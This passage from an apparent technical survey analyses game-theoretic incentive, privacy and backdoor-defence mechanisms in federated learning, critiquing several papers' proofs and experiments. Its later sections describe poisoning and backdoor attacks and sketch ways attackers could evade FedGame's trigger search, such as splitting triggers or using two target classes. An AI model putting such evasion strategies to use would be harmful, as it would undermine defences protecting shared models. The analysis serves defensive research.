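| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | −1.33C |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −9.33C |
| 3 | 2 | −4.5 | 17.33C |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −6.67C |

If client 1 tripled its gradient here, it would pay $48.67C$ instead of receiving $1.33C$, which is enough to deter it if $C$ is large. But client 3 pays $17.33C$ despite being honest, and it keeps paying every round even though the model has stopped changing.

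Chakarov and colleagues prove an approximate form of incentive compatibility. They choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and set $C$ in proportion to $1/(N\varepsilon)$, with a factor that depends on the round. If all other clients are honest, a client's best update then differs from its honest one by at most about $\varepsilon$, and the most it can gain by lying is proportional to $\varepsilon/N$. The proof assumes bowl-shaped losses and a limit on how quickly a client's reward changes with the model.

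They also derive an upper bound on each client's total payment. The bound increases with the differences between clients in gradient size and noise. If those differences stay fixed, it falls in proportion to $1/N$. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles $C$, so a stricter honesty requirement makes clients with large updates pay more. The published bound leaves out this division by $\varepsilon$, so it understates the payments when $\varepsilon$ is small.

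The guarantee covers clients that scale up their updates, add noise, or change direction, as long as their updates still move the model at least as far in the honest direction as honest updates would. It does not cover clients that send too little. If client 3 sent zero, it would receive 2.92C instead of paying 17.33C. It would also get a worse model, but a free-rider with no use for the model could collect money every round.

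In the experiments, three clients trained on handwriting, tweets or Shakespeare's text. One multiplied its gradients by a fixed factor and the other two were honest. Without the charge, exaggeration benefited the client on handwriting and Shakespeare, but a large enough $C$ removed the benefit. On tweets, exaggeration brought little benefit even without a charge. The results were similar when the server used a median or federated averaging. Because the other two clients never exaggerated, the experiments tested whether one client would want to leave an honest equilibrium, but not whether clients would reach it.

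### Paying only for updates that pass a test

The aggregator can also judge each update by how well it performs. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in which the aggregator keeps a private set of 200 clean, labelled examples. It runs each client's model on them and accepts the model if its loss is below 2.5. It pays 10 for each accepted model and nothing for the rest, and averages only the accepted ones.

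The game is Bayesian because the server knows what share of clients is malicious but not which ones they are. A client whose update passes with probability $p$ expects to earn $10p - 2$, which is its expected payment minus its cost of 2. An honest client that always passes earns 8, and an attacker that never passes loses 2. Joining honestly is worthwhile if honest updates pass more than 20 percent of the time.

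Commey and colleagues simulated 100 clients for 40 rounds on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Malicious clients replaced every label with the next one, so that a 3 became a 4. With half the clients malicious, the final accuracies were:

| Method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| Krum | 81.6% | 0.3% |
| Payment mechanism | 96.7% | 80.7% |

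Krum's accuracy on clothing is far below the 10 percent expected from guessing. This would make sense if Krum had selected a poisoned update, since a model trained on shifted labels is almost always wrong. Krum has no guarantee at this share of attackers, whereas the payment mechanism, like FLTrust, relies on clean data instead of an honest majority.

The simulated attackers attacked in every round regardless of payment, so the high accuracy shows that the test filtered out their updates, not that payments deterred anyone. The reported finances are not evidence of deterrence either. The 50 honest clients could have earned at most 20,000 over 40 rounds, but the paper reports a total of 31,200. That equals the average honest client's profit per round multiplied by all 100 clients and 40 rounds, so the total appears to count attackers as if they had been honest.

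The test is also easy to pass without training. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, which is below the limit of 2.5. A free-rider could return the model it received and collect 10 at almost no cost, while an honest client makes a profit of 8. The proofs don't cover this case because they assign the same cost of 2 to every client that sends an update. A stricter limit would help in the first rounds, but once the shared model is good, an unchanged copy of it will pass any limit that honest updates pass, so the server would have to pay for improvement over the current model instead.

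### Attackers who do not want the money

Payment minus cost leaves out what an attacker gains from damaging the model. Suppose that getting a poisoned update accepted is worth $D$ to the attacker, in addition to the payment. If the update passes with probability $p$, attacking yields $p(10 + D) - 2$ and honesty yields 8, so attacking is better when

$$D > \frac{10(1-p)}{p}$$

If the test lets through 5 percent of poisoned updates, an attack is worthwhile only if the damage is worth more than 190 to the attacker. If it lets through half, the threshold falls to 10. If it lets through all of them, any gain from damage makes the attack worthwhile.

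Backdoors are close to this last case. Tests on clean examples miss them, so the server would pay the attacker for planting one. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. Their claim that poisoning is irrational therefore holds only for clients who want the money and whose attacks show up on clean data.

Raising the payment does not solve this. An attacker then loses more when the test rejects its update, but an attacker whose updates always pass also earns the higher payment. Dorner and colleagues propose a penalty that accounts for the attacker's gain from damage, but only up to the value the designer allowed for.

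All three payment rules also require the server to see individual updates, or at least their sizes, which secure aggregation hides. Commey and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, so it never marks a good update as bad to avoid paying for it.

### Paying clients for agreeing with each other

If there is no clean test set, the aggregator can compare clients with one another. But clients can agree without doing any work, for example by all giving the same answer to every question. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) adapt a method economists call peer prediction, which pays people for agreeing more often than chance would explain.

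Each client answers many small questions. The answers can be labels for images in a shared dataset, or the plus and minus signs in the client's update, which give the direction in which each model parameter should move. The payment rule pairs the client with a peer. For each scored question, it pays the client 1 if the two give the same answer and subtracts 1 if the client's answer to one unrelated question matches the peer's answer to another. A client that always answers "plus" matches its peer equally often in both comparisons, so it earns nothing on average.

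Suppose plus and minus are equally likely to be correct, and honest clients are right 80 percent of the time. Two honest clients agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their answers to unrelated questions match half the time, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per question on average.

Now suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the clients is malicious and reverses every answer. An honest client's average payment becomes

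$$0.18 \times (1 - 2\lambda)$$

An honest client earns 0.072 if 30 percent of clients are malicious, zero if half are, and −0.036 if 60 percent are. A client that reverses its answers earns the same amount with the opposite sign, so honesty pays better than reversing if fewer than half the clients are malicious, and worse if more than half are.

Witt and colleagues prove this limit for two equally likely answers and errors equally common in both directions. With more than two possible answers, the limit depends on which mistakes honest and malicious clients tend to make. If all clients agreed to call cats dogs and dogs cats, they would earn the same as honest clients, because the rule has no outside source of truth. If only a minority of clients use such a swap, they earn less than the honest ones.

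An earlier rule, Correlated Agreement, lacks this protection. It estimates which pairs of answers tend to occur together, then pays for those pairs. A client that reverses every answer earns full pay because its answers are perfectly predictable. The new rule pays only for identical answers, and it is called "knowledge-free" because it needs no such estimate.

It does need honest clients to agree on the same answer more often than chance, and to give any two different answers less often than chance. With two possible answers, this means every client must be right more than half the time. Witt and colleagues checked the condition for five clients learning to recognise digits. It held for every pair of clients, even when the digits were distributed so unevenly that the shared model's accuracy was only 56 percent. Honest clients then earned 0.039 on average, and a single client that deviated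 earned −0.039.

The condition fails if clients have nothing in common. If one client has seen only cats and another only dogs, each gives one fixed answer to every question, and both earn zero however honest they are. Clients with unusual data are at a disadvantage here, as they are under the penalties for standing out.

Witt and colleagues also applied the rule to a factory's inspection system, in which five clients trained on 672 images of circuit boards to detect missing components. The rule paid the clients similar amounts, except for one with poor data, which received less. In a test on language models, clients trained small add-on sets of parameters for general text, finance, medicine and computer code. Over ten rounds, free-riders earned close to zero and clients that reversed the signs of their updates earned strongly negative amounts. These tests show that the payments rank scripted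 behaviours correctly. Low pay does not keep a poisoned update out of the model, so the aggregator still needs a filter against attackers who do not care about pay.

### The price of gaming

When a score determines payment, clients have a reason to improve the score instead of the model. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) treat this as a problem for the whole platform, meaning the server and its rules. The platform decides how to evaluate models, which results to disclose, how to reward clients, and whom to audit and punish. Clients then choose whether to take part and how to behave.

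Kim and colleagues distinguish the metric that the platform observes from welfare, which is the performance that matters in use. A client games the metric if it raises the metric without improving welfare. The price of gaming is the share of welfare lost as a result:

$$\text{PoG} = \frac{W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{gaming}}}{W_{\text{aligned}}}$$

$W_{\text{aligned}}$ is welfare when clients behave as intended, and $W_{\text{gaming}}$ is welfare at an equilibrium where they are free to game.

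In one experiment, 30 clients learned to sort clothing into ten classes. The platform published the accuracy on five classes, and welfare was measured as accuracy on the other five. In the gaming scenario, 30 percent of the clients ignored the unpublished classes and trained for the published test. Published accuracy rose from 86.8 to 97.2 percent, while accuracy on the unpublished classes fell from 89.8 to 86.2 percent. The price of gaming, which is the relative drop in welfare, was 4 percent. Overall accuracy rose slightly, so an operator who watched only the overall and published figures would have thought the model had improved.

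In a more abstract simulation, also with 30 percent of clients gaming, the price of gaming was 66 percent. The metric fell from 0.95 to 0.36, a drop any operator would notice, although Kim and colleagues describe the visible indicators as still healthy. The clothing experiment is the better example of hidden harm, though the harm is much smaller.

The measure depends on the baseline. In a test with one defence, a poisoning attack produced a price of −32 percent, meaning welfare was higher with the attack than without it. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the baseline was poor, since a defence can suppress useful updates even when nobody attacks.

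### How strong should sanctions be?

Kim and colleagues write a client's payoff as $V - \alpha D$. Here $V$ is what the client gains from its behaviour before sanctions, $D$ is the expected rate at which the platform detects violations, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the sanction. They define two thresholds:

- $\alpha_{\min}$ is the level above which harmful gaming is no longer any client's best choice.
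- $\alpha_{\text{benign}}$ is the level above which useful cooperation between clients, such as pooling data, stops being worthwhile because the platform may punish it as well.

The platform should set $\alpha$ between $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\text{benign}}$. Kim and colleagues claim that this is always possible because $\alpha_{\min}$ cannot exceed $\alpha_{\text{benign}}$, but their assumptions do not imply this. Suppose gaming is worth 10 to a client, cooperation is worth 1, and each adds one expected violation. Stopping the gaming takes a sanction of 10, but any sanction above 1 stops the cooperation. No sanction level can therefore stop gaming and preserve cooperation unless the platform's audits can distinguish between them.

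Sanctions had little effect in the simulation. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the price of gaming from 67 to 64 percent and left participation almost unchanged. Disclosure involved a trade-off. When the platform cut the weight of the public metric from 100 to 20 percent and relied more on private tests, the gap between the metric and welfare shrank from 0.058 to 0.011. But participation fell from 67 to 60 percent, and the price of gaming rose from 64 to 68 percent.

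### Choosing which clients to audit

A platform that can afford only a few audits has to choose the most useful ones. Kim and colleagues assume that each further audit adds less benefit, for example because two audits may expose the same scheme. Under their greedy rule, the platform first selects the client whose audit has the largest expected benefit, then keeps adding the client that most increases the total expected benefit until the budget runs out.

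Suppose there are six suspected violations. Auditing client A would expose violations 1 to 4, client B violations 1, 2 and 5, and client C violations 3, 4 and 6. With a budget of two audits, the greedy rule chooses A first and then B or C, which exposes five violations. Auditing B and C would expose all six. By a classical theorem, the greedy choice always achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible benefit.

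The guarantee applies to the platform's estimate of the benefit. If the platform misjudges which clients are risky, the rule audits the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues tested a related problem, estimating the price of gaming from a random sample of clients, using six gaming scenarios and a warning threshold of 5 percent. Auditing a tenth of the clients gave estimates with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they audited half. At every sample size tested, the estimates flagged every scenario above the threshold and raised one false alarm.

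Privacy protection can make audits less informative. When clients added random noise to their updates, the price of gaming, measured against a noise-free baseline, doubled from 5.5 to 11 percent. Most of that increase came from the noise, which lowered welfare even when nobody gamed. When outcomes with and without gaming were compared at the same noise level, the accuracy lost to gaming rose only from 5.4 to 6.3 percentage points.

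In this framework, the platform audits the clients. It holds the private test results, decides whom to investigate and imposes the sanctions. Kim and colleagues model it as a designer that pursues welfare, so it gains nothing from misreporting a test or punishing an honest client. It also posts no deposit that it could lose for doing either.

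## Games in which the aggregator spies on clients

An aggregator that pays clients fairly and combines their updates correctly can still use the updates to reconstruct the clients' data. Clients can make this harder by distorting their updates, usually with random noise, but distortion also makes the shared model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues model this conflict as a game between the clients and a semi-honest aggregator, which they first called the Federated Learning Security Game and later the Federated Learning Privacy Game. They ask when spying takes so much effort that the aggregator would rather not try.

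### What each side wants

Client $k$ chooses a distortion $d_k$ between 0 and 1, which is the distance between the update it computed and the one it sends. The aggregator chooses $T$, the number of steps for which it tries to reconstruct each client's data. It starts with made-up data. At each step, it calculates the update those data would produce and adjusts the data to bring that update closer to the one it received. If $T = 0$, the aggregator does not attack.

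A client's payoff is

$$U_k = \alpha_k A_k - \beta_k L_k - \gamma_k P(d_k)$$

Here $A_k$ is the shared model's accuracy for client $k$, which depends on everyone's distortion. $L_k$ is the leakage of the client's data, and $P(d_k)$ is the overhead of protection, such as extra computing. The weights $\alpha_k$, $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ add up to 1 and reflect how much the client cares about each term.

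The aggregator's payoff is

$$U_a = v\sum_k L_k - c\,N\,E(T), \qquad E(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{T^y}$$

The aggregator places weight $v$ on data and weight $c$ on effort, where $v + c = 1$. $N$ is the number of clients. $E(T)$ is the effort per client on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y$ sets how quickly it rises.

Leakage is 0 if the aggregator does not attack. If it does, leakage is 1 minus the average distance between its reconstructions and the real data, with distance expressed as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The average includes the early, poor reconstructions. If the first nine are as far from the real data as possible and the tenth is perfect, leakage is 10 percent, even though the aggregator has an exact copy.

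The aggregator's payoff does not depend on the shared model, and because the aggregator is semi-honest, it still computes the aggregate correctly. The game therefore does not model tampering, and its results about spying do not apply to an aggregator that tampers, because a manipulated model could make reconstruction easier.

### The oracle's estimates

Neither side can calculate these payoffs exactly. The aggregator has no original data to compare its reconstruction with, and a client does not know how hard the aggregator is trying to reconstruct its data. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduce an "oracle" that gives the players lower and upper bounds on their payoffs for every combination of choices.

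The oracle derives its bounds from the speed at which standard optimisation algorithms reduce their error. For two common algorithms, AdaGrad and Adam, the average error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. In simplified notation, the lower bound on leakage is then

$$L_{\text{low}} = 1 - b\,d_k - \frac{r}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $b$ measures how well distortion hides the data and $r$ is the reconstruction error after one step. The derivation assumes that $b + r$ is at most 1, which keeps the bound from falling below zero.

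In a robust equilibrium, each player chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, given what the others do. The aggregator therefore maximises its payoff assuming that leakage is at its lower bound.

### When spying does not pay

The aggregator's best choice is not to attack if every amount of effort would cost more than the data are worth, even when clients send undistorted updates:

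$$v\left(1 - \frac{r}{\sqrt{T}}\right) < c\,E(T) \quad \text{for every } T \geq 1$$

The number of clients cancels out because value and effort both grow in proportion to it.

As in the vehicular game, clients have no reason to defend themselves if no attack is coming, so the condition has to hold at zero distortion. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which heavy distortion alone deters the aggregator from attacking. They call this an equilibrium, but that contradicts their own proof.

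Suppose that $v = 0.3$, $c = 0.7$, $y = 1$ and $r = 0.8$. The table shows the aggregator's worst-case payoff per client.

| Steps | Leakage | Value of data | Cost of effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.525 | −0.345 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.276 | 0.693 | −0.417 |

Longer attacks result in a net loss for the attacker, but a one-step attack is profitable because the cost formula assigns zero cost to the first step. Under the published assumptions, the no-attack condition can never hold, whatever numbers are chosen, because $r$ is below 1 and one step at zero cost therefore always recovers some information. Zhang and colleagues present an example in which every attack results in a net loss at any distortion, but this requires $r$ to be above 1, which would make leakage negative after one step.

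Subtracting a fixed amount from the aggregator's payoff when it starts an attack can restore the result. If this amount is 0.10 per client, the aggregator loses 0.04 from a single-step attack and more from longer ones. It then does best not to attack, and the clients do best not to distort their updates.

The published theorem has a second error, which is that it tests the condition at the number of steps where the aggregator's payoff is supposed to peak. Under the theorem's assumptions, that number is below one and the payoff is at a minimum there, and it rises with every step after the first. An aggregator that found spying worthwhile would therefore run as many steps as it could. The same error undermines another theorem meant to limit the attack to a chosen number of steps.

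### If the aggregator values the data more

Suppose the data are worth more to the aggregator than the clients think, while its costs, including the fixed cost of 0.10, stay the same. A one-step attack becomes profitable once $v$ exceeds 0.5. Above about 0.88, the aggregator switches from one step to the maximum (10,000 in the paper's example), and leakage jumps from 20 to 99 percent. A small error in estimating $v$ near this point would expose almost all the data.

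Clients would benefit from being able to commit to a level of distortion in advance. At $v = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, a distortion just above 0.17 makes every attack unprofitable. But clients and the aggregator choose at the same time in this game, so clients cannot make a binding promise to keep distorting their updates if the aggregator does not attack.

The condition also assumes that the aggregator is pessimistic about leakage. In the example with $v = 0.3$ and the fixed cost, the upper bound on leakage after one step is at least 80 percent, so an aggregator that expected leakage to reach that bound would expect to gain at least 0.14 per client. Clients who want to be sure that spying is unprofitable need to use the upper bound, but it is of little use here because it is at least 75 percent at every distortion the model allows.

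### Who could act as the oracle?

The aggregator knows what spying costs and how much it values the data, but it has a reason to tell clients that spying is unprofitable. Clients know their own data but not the aggregator's methods or motives. An independent laboratory could run known attacks on sample data and publish the results, but it would still have to guess $v$, and its estimates would become outdated as soon as someone found a cheaper attack.

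The bounds are also hard to establish. They assume that different data produce different updates, and that the distance between two updates limits the distance between the data behind them. Zhang and colleagues restrict this part of the analysis to updates computed from a single record. Updates in federated learning usually combine many records, and different sets of records can have the same average. The bounds on accuracy come from a linear model, so they do not directly apply to neural networks.

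The game also models encryption as a form of distortion that may reduce accuracy. But clients could use secure aggregation to protect their data without the loss of accuracy that the game depends on.

### An oracle that gives private advice

In a second version of the game, the oracle also recommends actions. It draws a pair of actions at random with known probabilities, then privately tells the client whether to protect its update and the aggregator whether to attack. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player expects to gain by disobeying. Zhang and colleagues combine this condition with the payoff bounds and look for cases in which the oracle never recommends an attack.

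However, a client that hears "protect" from such an oracle knows that no attack is coming, so it would disobey to get a higher payoff. The oracle can therefore only tell the client not to protect its update. The aggregator will then obey the advice not to attack only if attacking an unprotected update would leave it worse off, which is the no-attack condition again. For the client to follow advice to protect, the oracle would have to recommend an attack some of the time. Zhang and colleagues consider their conditions easy to satisfy because the payoff differences can take any value, but protection without an attack always lowers the client's payoff.

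### Clients that choose their own noise

Other privacy games assume that leakage occurs and harms clients, instead of modeling the aggregator's decision to attack. They predict how much noise clients will add.

Most of these games use differential privacy, which limits how much a message can reveal about any one record. Its basic form ensures that changing one record changes the probability of any message by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability can rise by about 11 percent, and at $\varepsilon = 1$, it can almost triple. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise.

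A client gets the full privacy benefit of its own noise but shares the loss of accuracy with everyone else. In *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, Hong and Duan (2023) measure the resulting waste by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the clients' total cost at equilibrium to the lowest total they could achieve together, and find that this ratio has no upper limit.

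A simplified version shows why. Suppose that $N$ identical clients send noisy updates and the aggregator takes an ordinary average. The model's error is proportional to the noise left in the average, and each client's privacy loss is inversely proportional to its own noise. At equilibrium, each client adds $\sqrt{N}$ times as much noise as would be best for the group, and the ratio of total costs is

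$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

With 100 clients, each adds ten times too much noise and the total cost is about five times the minimum.

Hong and Duan use a different aggregation rule, which gives noisier updates less weight. The noise level they derive is not an equilibrium under that rule when clients are identical. Any client could lower its cost by adding unlimited noise, because the aggregator would ignore its update and the other clients would keep the model accurate. The incentive to add noise is therefore stronger than they conclude.

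They propose charging clients for reports that differ from the average, as Dorner and colleagues do, but with a fixed compensation. The aggregator does not need to know how much noise a client added. However, such a charge applies whether a client adds noise for privacy or for sabotage. Chakarov and colleagues use the same term in their model for noise that protects data and noise that strategically hides it, so their charge for large updates also falls on clients that only want privacy.

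### Buying the model with less noise

Clients may care more about the model than about money. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Pagoti, Sinha and Sural, 2025) lets clients earn tokens for adding less noise and spend them on the latest shared model. Each client commits to one value of $\varepsilon$ at the start. Tokens expire after a set number of rounds, and clients may not train on a model older than that many rounds, so a client that adds too much noise will not have enough tokens to stay in.

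The aggregator can get clients to reduce their noise until the loss of privacy outweighs the benefit of a newer model, without knowing what privacy is worth to each client. It has no payoff of its own, so it has no reason to spy or withhold tokens.

The scheme relies on clients to report their $\varepsilon$ truthfully. Pagoti and colleagues consider lying unlikely because tokens are not money and extra noise would harm the model. But clients exchange tokens for the model, which they want. Pagoti and colleagues also assume that the model's value does not change when a single client adds less noise. If the same is true when one client adds more, a client could claim to add little noise but add a lot, and get both privacy and the model.

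Some games give the aggregator a more active role. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (2024) uses a Stackelberg game between the aggregator and the clients to set rewards and how often each client takes part. In *CoSIFL* (2025), the aggregator selects clients partly by their privacy noise. Selecting more clients offsets the noise by adding data to each step, but can slow the round.

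Noise can also affect people outside the exchange between client and aggregator. *Multi-Hop Privacy Propagation for Differentially Private Federated Learning in Social Networks* (2025) considers client data that also reveal something about the client's friends and friends of friends. It compares equilibria in which clients take this wider leakage into account with equilibria in which they consider only leakage about themselves.

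### Large groups and an objection

An equilibrium is hard to compute when each client's best noise level depends on everyone else's. Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning*, simplify the problem by letting each client respond only to the average noise level. Clients choose from a fixed list of levels and weigh training loss against leakage according to their own preferences. Zhao and Chen prove that an equilibrium exists. In tests that included recognising handwritten digits, letting clients choose their own levels balanced privacy and accuracy as well as imposing one level on everyone did. However, their bound on leakage approaches zero as the number of clients grows, so in the limit no client has a privacy reason to add noise.

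Zhao and Chen also object to games in which clients distort their finished updates, as they do in the game of Zhang and colleagues. In the version they examine, client $k$ adds a distortion $\delta_k$ to its local model $w_k$ and tries to minimise

$$F_k(w) - \beta_k\lVert \delta_k\rVert^2$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the shared model's loss on the client's data. They conclude that every equilibrium has zero distortion.

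But zero is the worst choice under this formula. A client can increase $\delta_k$ and shift $w_k$ by the same amount in the opposite direction. Its report and the shared model stay the same while its cost falls without limit, so this game has no equilibrium unless something limits the distortion. This problem does not arise in Zhang and colleagues' game, where distortion cannot exceed 1 and clients who care enough about leakage can prefer a positive amount.

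## Defences that solve a game in each round

In the defences FedGame and FedBBA, the aggregator protects the shared model from clients that plant backdoors, whereas in the privacy games clients protect themselves from the aggregator. In each round, the defending aggregator inspects every client's update and calculates new weights, assuming that the attacker will adapt to the defence. Both defences treat each round as a separate game, unlike defences that plan across rounds.

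### How FedGame scores clients

Because tests on clean data miss backdoors, Jia and colleagues have the aggregator search for the trigger itself. Their defence, FedGame, dates from 2023 and requires root data. In each round, the aggregator takes four steps:

1. It adds the plain average of all updates to the current model. If clients are planting a backdoor, this auxiliary model probably contains it, so the aggregator does not send it out.
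2. It searches the auxiliary model for a trigger. The default search method, Neural Cleanse, finds the smallest change to the inputs that makes the model assign them to a given class, and repeats this for every class. If one class needs an unusually small change, it is probably the attacker's target.
3. It stamps the reconstructed trigger on the root data and runs each client's model on the stamped images to calculate a score.
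4. It averages the updates again, this time weighting each one by its client's score.

The score of client $i$ is

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x \oplus \delta) = y\right]$$

Here $D$ is the root data, $f_i$ is the client's model, $x \oplus \delta$ is an image with the reconstructed trigger, and $y$ is the suspected target class. The bracket equals 1 if the model predicts that class and 0 otherwise.

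Suppose that six of ten clients are compromised and that their models assign 99 percent of the stamped images to the target class. Each compromised client scores 0.01. An honest client's model is unaffected by the trigger and assigns only about 10 percent of the images to that class, the share that really belongs there, so the client scores 0.90. The six compromised clients then have 0.06/3.66, or 1.6 percent, of the total weight, compared with 60 percent in a plain average.

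The score depends on what a model does, so an attacker cannot raise it just by making its parameters resemble those of honest clients. The formula also does not use the root data's labels, which allows the aggregator to use images from a different domain, such as traffic signs for a model that classifies animals and vehicles.

### The attacker's trade-off

The attacker decides how much to poison. For each compromised client, it adds poisoned copies of a fraction $r_i$ of the training examples. At $r_i = 1$, half of the enlarged training set carries the trigger. More poisoning strengthens the backdoor but lowers the client's score. Jia and colleagues express this conflict as a minimax game:

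$$\min_{\delta,\,y}\ \max_{r,\,\tau}\left(\sum_{i \in A} p_i - \sum_{j \in H} p_j + \lambda\sum_{i \in A} r_i\right)$$

$A$ is the set of compromised clients and $H$ is the set of honest ones. The aggregator chooses the trigger $\delta$ and class $y$ to test for, and the attacker chooses its real trigger $\tau$ and the poisoning fractions. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker values poisoning relative to its score.

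Neither side can solve this game exactly. The aggregator does not know which clients are in $A$, so it uses the trigger search in place of the minimisation. The attacker does not know which trigger the aggregator will reconstruct, so it estimates its score by testing its own trigger on a tenth of its data. It tries poisoning fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and picks the one with the highest estimated $p_i + \lambda r_i$.

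This sum poorly describes what an attacker wants. Suppose that even a little poisoning plants a strong backdoor and reduces the score from 0.9 to 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum is 1.0 with full poisoning and 0.9 with none, so the attacker poisons as much as it can and the aggregator ignores its update. If $\lambda$ is below 0.9, the attacker does best by not poisoning. The attacker does no harm in either case, which may explain why FedGame's results hardly changed when Jia and colleagues varied $\lambda$ between 0.6 and 1.

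A more capable attacker would try to maximise the weight of its update multiplied by the strength of its backdoor. If its model assigns a share $b$ of stamped images to the target class, its score is $1-b$, and the product $b(1-b)$ is largest when $b$ is one half. Six such clients would each score 0.5 and together have 45 percent of the total weight. It is not known whether half-learned backdoors would add up to a working one in the shared model, because no attacker in the tests had this aim.

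### Results on digits and photographs

Jia and colleagues tested FedGame on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided 90 percent of the training images among ten clients, six of them compromised, and trained for 200 rounds with every client taking part in each round. The aggregator kept the other 10 percent as root data. For CIFAR10, this was 5,000 images, slightly more than the average client's 4,500.

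In the scaling attack, compromised clients multiplied their poisoned updates by 10/6. These are the 2023 results for photographs distributed evenly among the clients:

| Method | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 81.08% | 8.39% |
| Plain averaging | 80.51% | 99.80% |
| Krum | 76.44% | 99.94% |
| Median | 80.17% | 99.82% |
| FLTrust | 75.71% | 99.46% |
| FedGame | 74.81% | 8.92% |

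FedGame reduced the attack success rate almost to that of an unattacked model. The unattacked model's rate is above zero, presumably because images that really belong to the target class count as successes. With FedGame, accuracy was about six points lower than with plain averaging and no attack, probably because ignoring six clients also discards their clean data. On the digits, where less data is enough, accuracy fell by only half a point.

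Krum and the median need an honest majority, so FLTrust is the fairest comparison for FedGame. FLTrust did much better on the digits, where the attack succeeded 16.01 percent of the time, though the rate under FedGame was lower, at 9.72 percent. When Jia and colleagues compromised eight of the ten clients in the digit experiment, the attack succeeded 99.95 percent of the time under FLTrust and 9.84 percent under FedGame.

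The low success rates held up under many changes to the set-up:

| Change | Attack success rate under FedGame |
|---|---|
| Photographs distributed unevenly among clients | 11.76% |
| Traffic signs as root data for the photographs | 9.24% |
| 100 clients, 60 of them compromised, photographs | 10.82% |
| Root data reduced to 1 percent of the clients' data | 9.71% |
| Attacker optimises the pattern of its trigger | 12.43% |
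| Aggregator cuts its trigger search from 100 steps to 20 | 13.23% |

The last result matters because the aggregator cannot check its reconstruction against the real trigger. A rough reconstruction is good enough if compromised models react to it and honest ones do not. Scoring took 0.148 seconds per client on one graphics processor, so scoring ten thousand phones in a round would take about 25 minutes, or less with several processors.

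### What the theorem guarantees

Jia and colleagues also prove a theorem that compares the model trained under attack with the one that FedGame would have produced without an attack. It gives an upper limit on the distance between their parameters after many rounds. The main assumptions are:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least $\mu$.
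- The gradient never has a length greater than $M$.
- The attack changes each client's share of the total weight by a factor between $1-r$ and $1+r$, where $r$ is the sum of the poisoning fractions of all compromised clients.

Neural networks do not meet the first assumption, so the theorem does not apply to the models in the experiments.

The theorem is also weak for models that do meet the assumptions. If the compromised clients end up with no weight at all, the limit on the distance is

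$$\frac{2\eta r M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu+\eta^2L^2}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. This is at least $2rM/\mu$ for every learning rate that the theorem allows, and any weight left to the compromised clients makes it larger. But the first two assumptions already imply that no two models can be more than $2M/\mu$ apart. The gradients at two points differ by at most $2M$, and strong convexity makes them differ by at least $\mu$ times the distance between the points. The theorem therefore adds information only if $r$ is below 1.

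In the digit experiments, the scores of the compromised clients soon fell to almost zero. If all ten clients would have had equal weight without the attack, the four honest clients' share of the total weight rose from 40 percent to nearly 100 percent, a factor of 2.5. The third assumption then requires $r$ to be at least 1.5. At that value, the theorem allows the attacked and clean models to be as far apart as any two models can be, so it guarantees nothing when the defence works as well as it did in these experiments.

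The theorem also does not show that play reaches an equilibrium. It takes the poisoning fractions as given, without showing that they are the attacker's best choice or that the reconstructed trigger is the aggregator's best choice. A limit on distance would not rule out a backdoor either, since a small change in the parameters may be enough to create one. The evidence for FedGame is therefore its performance against the attacks that Jia and colleagues simulated.

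### Attacks outside the original tests

FedGame reconstructs only one trigger and one target class per round. Suppose three compromised clients use one trigger and three others use a second trigger with a different target class. If the aggregator finds the first trigger and the second group's models ignore it, each client in the second group scores about 0.90, and the group keeps 43 percent of the total weight in that round. The aggregator might find the second trigger in the next round, but the first group would regain its weight. The published tests used one target class at a time.

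In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier triggers for ignoring how the shared model changes during training, and describe an attack that optimises the trigger to account for those changes. The optimised trigger in FedGame's tests does not account for them, since the attacker fits it to the current model and the attacker's own data. The FedGame experiments do not include the *A3FL* attack, although the two papers share an author and appeared at the same conference.

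Attackers can also evade the trigger search with a distributed backdoor attack, in which each compromised client trains on only one piece of the trigger. FedGame held this attack's success rate to 8.81 percent on evenly distributed photographs, but Jia and colleagues tested only the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) identify this as a gap in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, where they found that models trained on pieces often react to a single piece. In those models, the best piece reached a median of 86 percent of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19 percent in models trained on the whole trigger.

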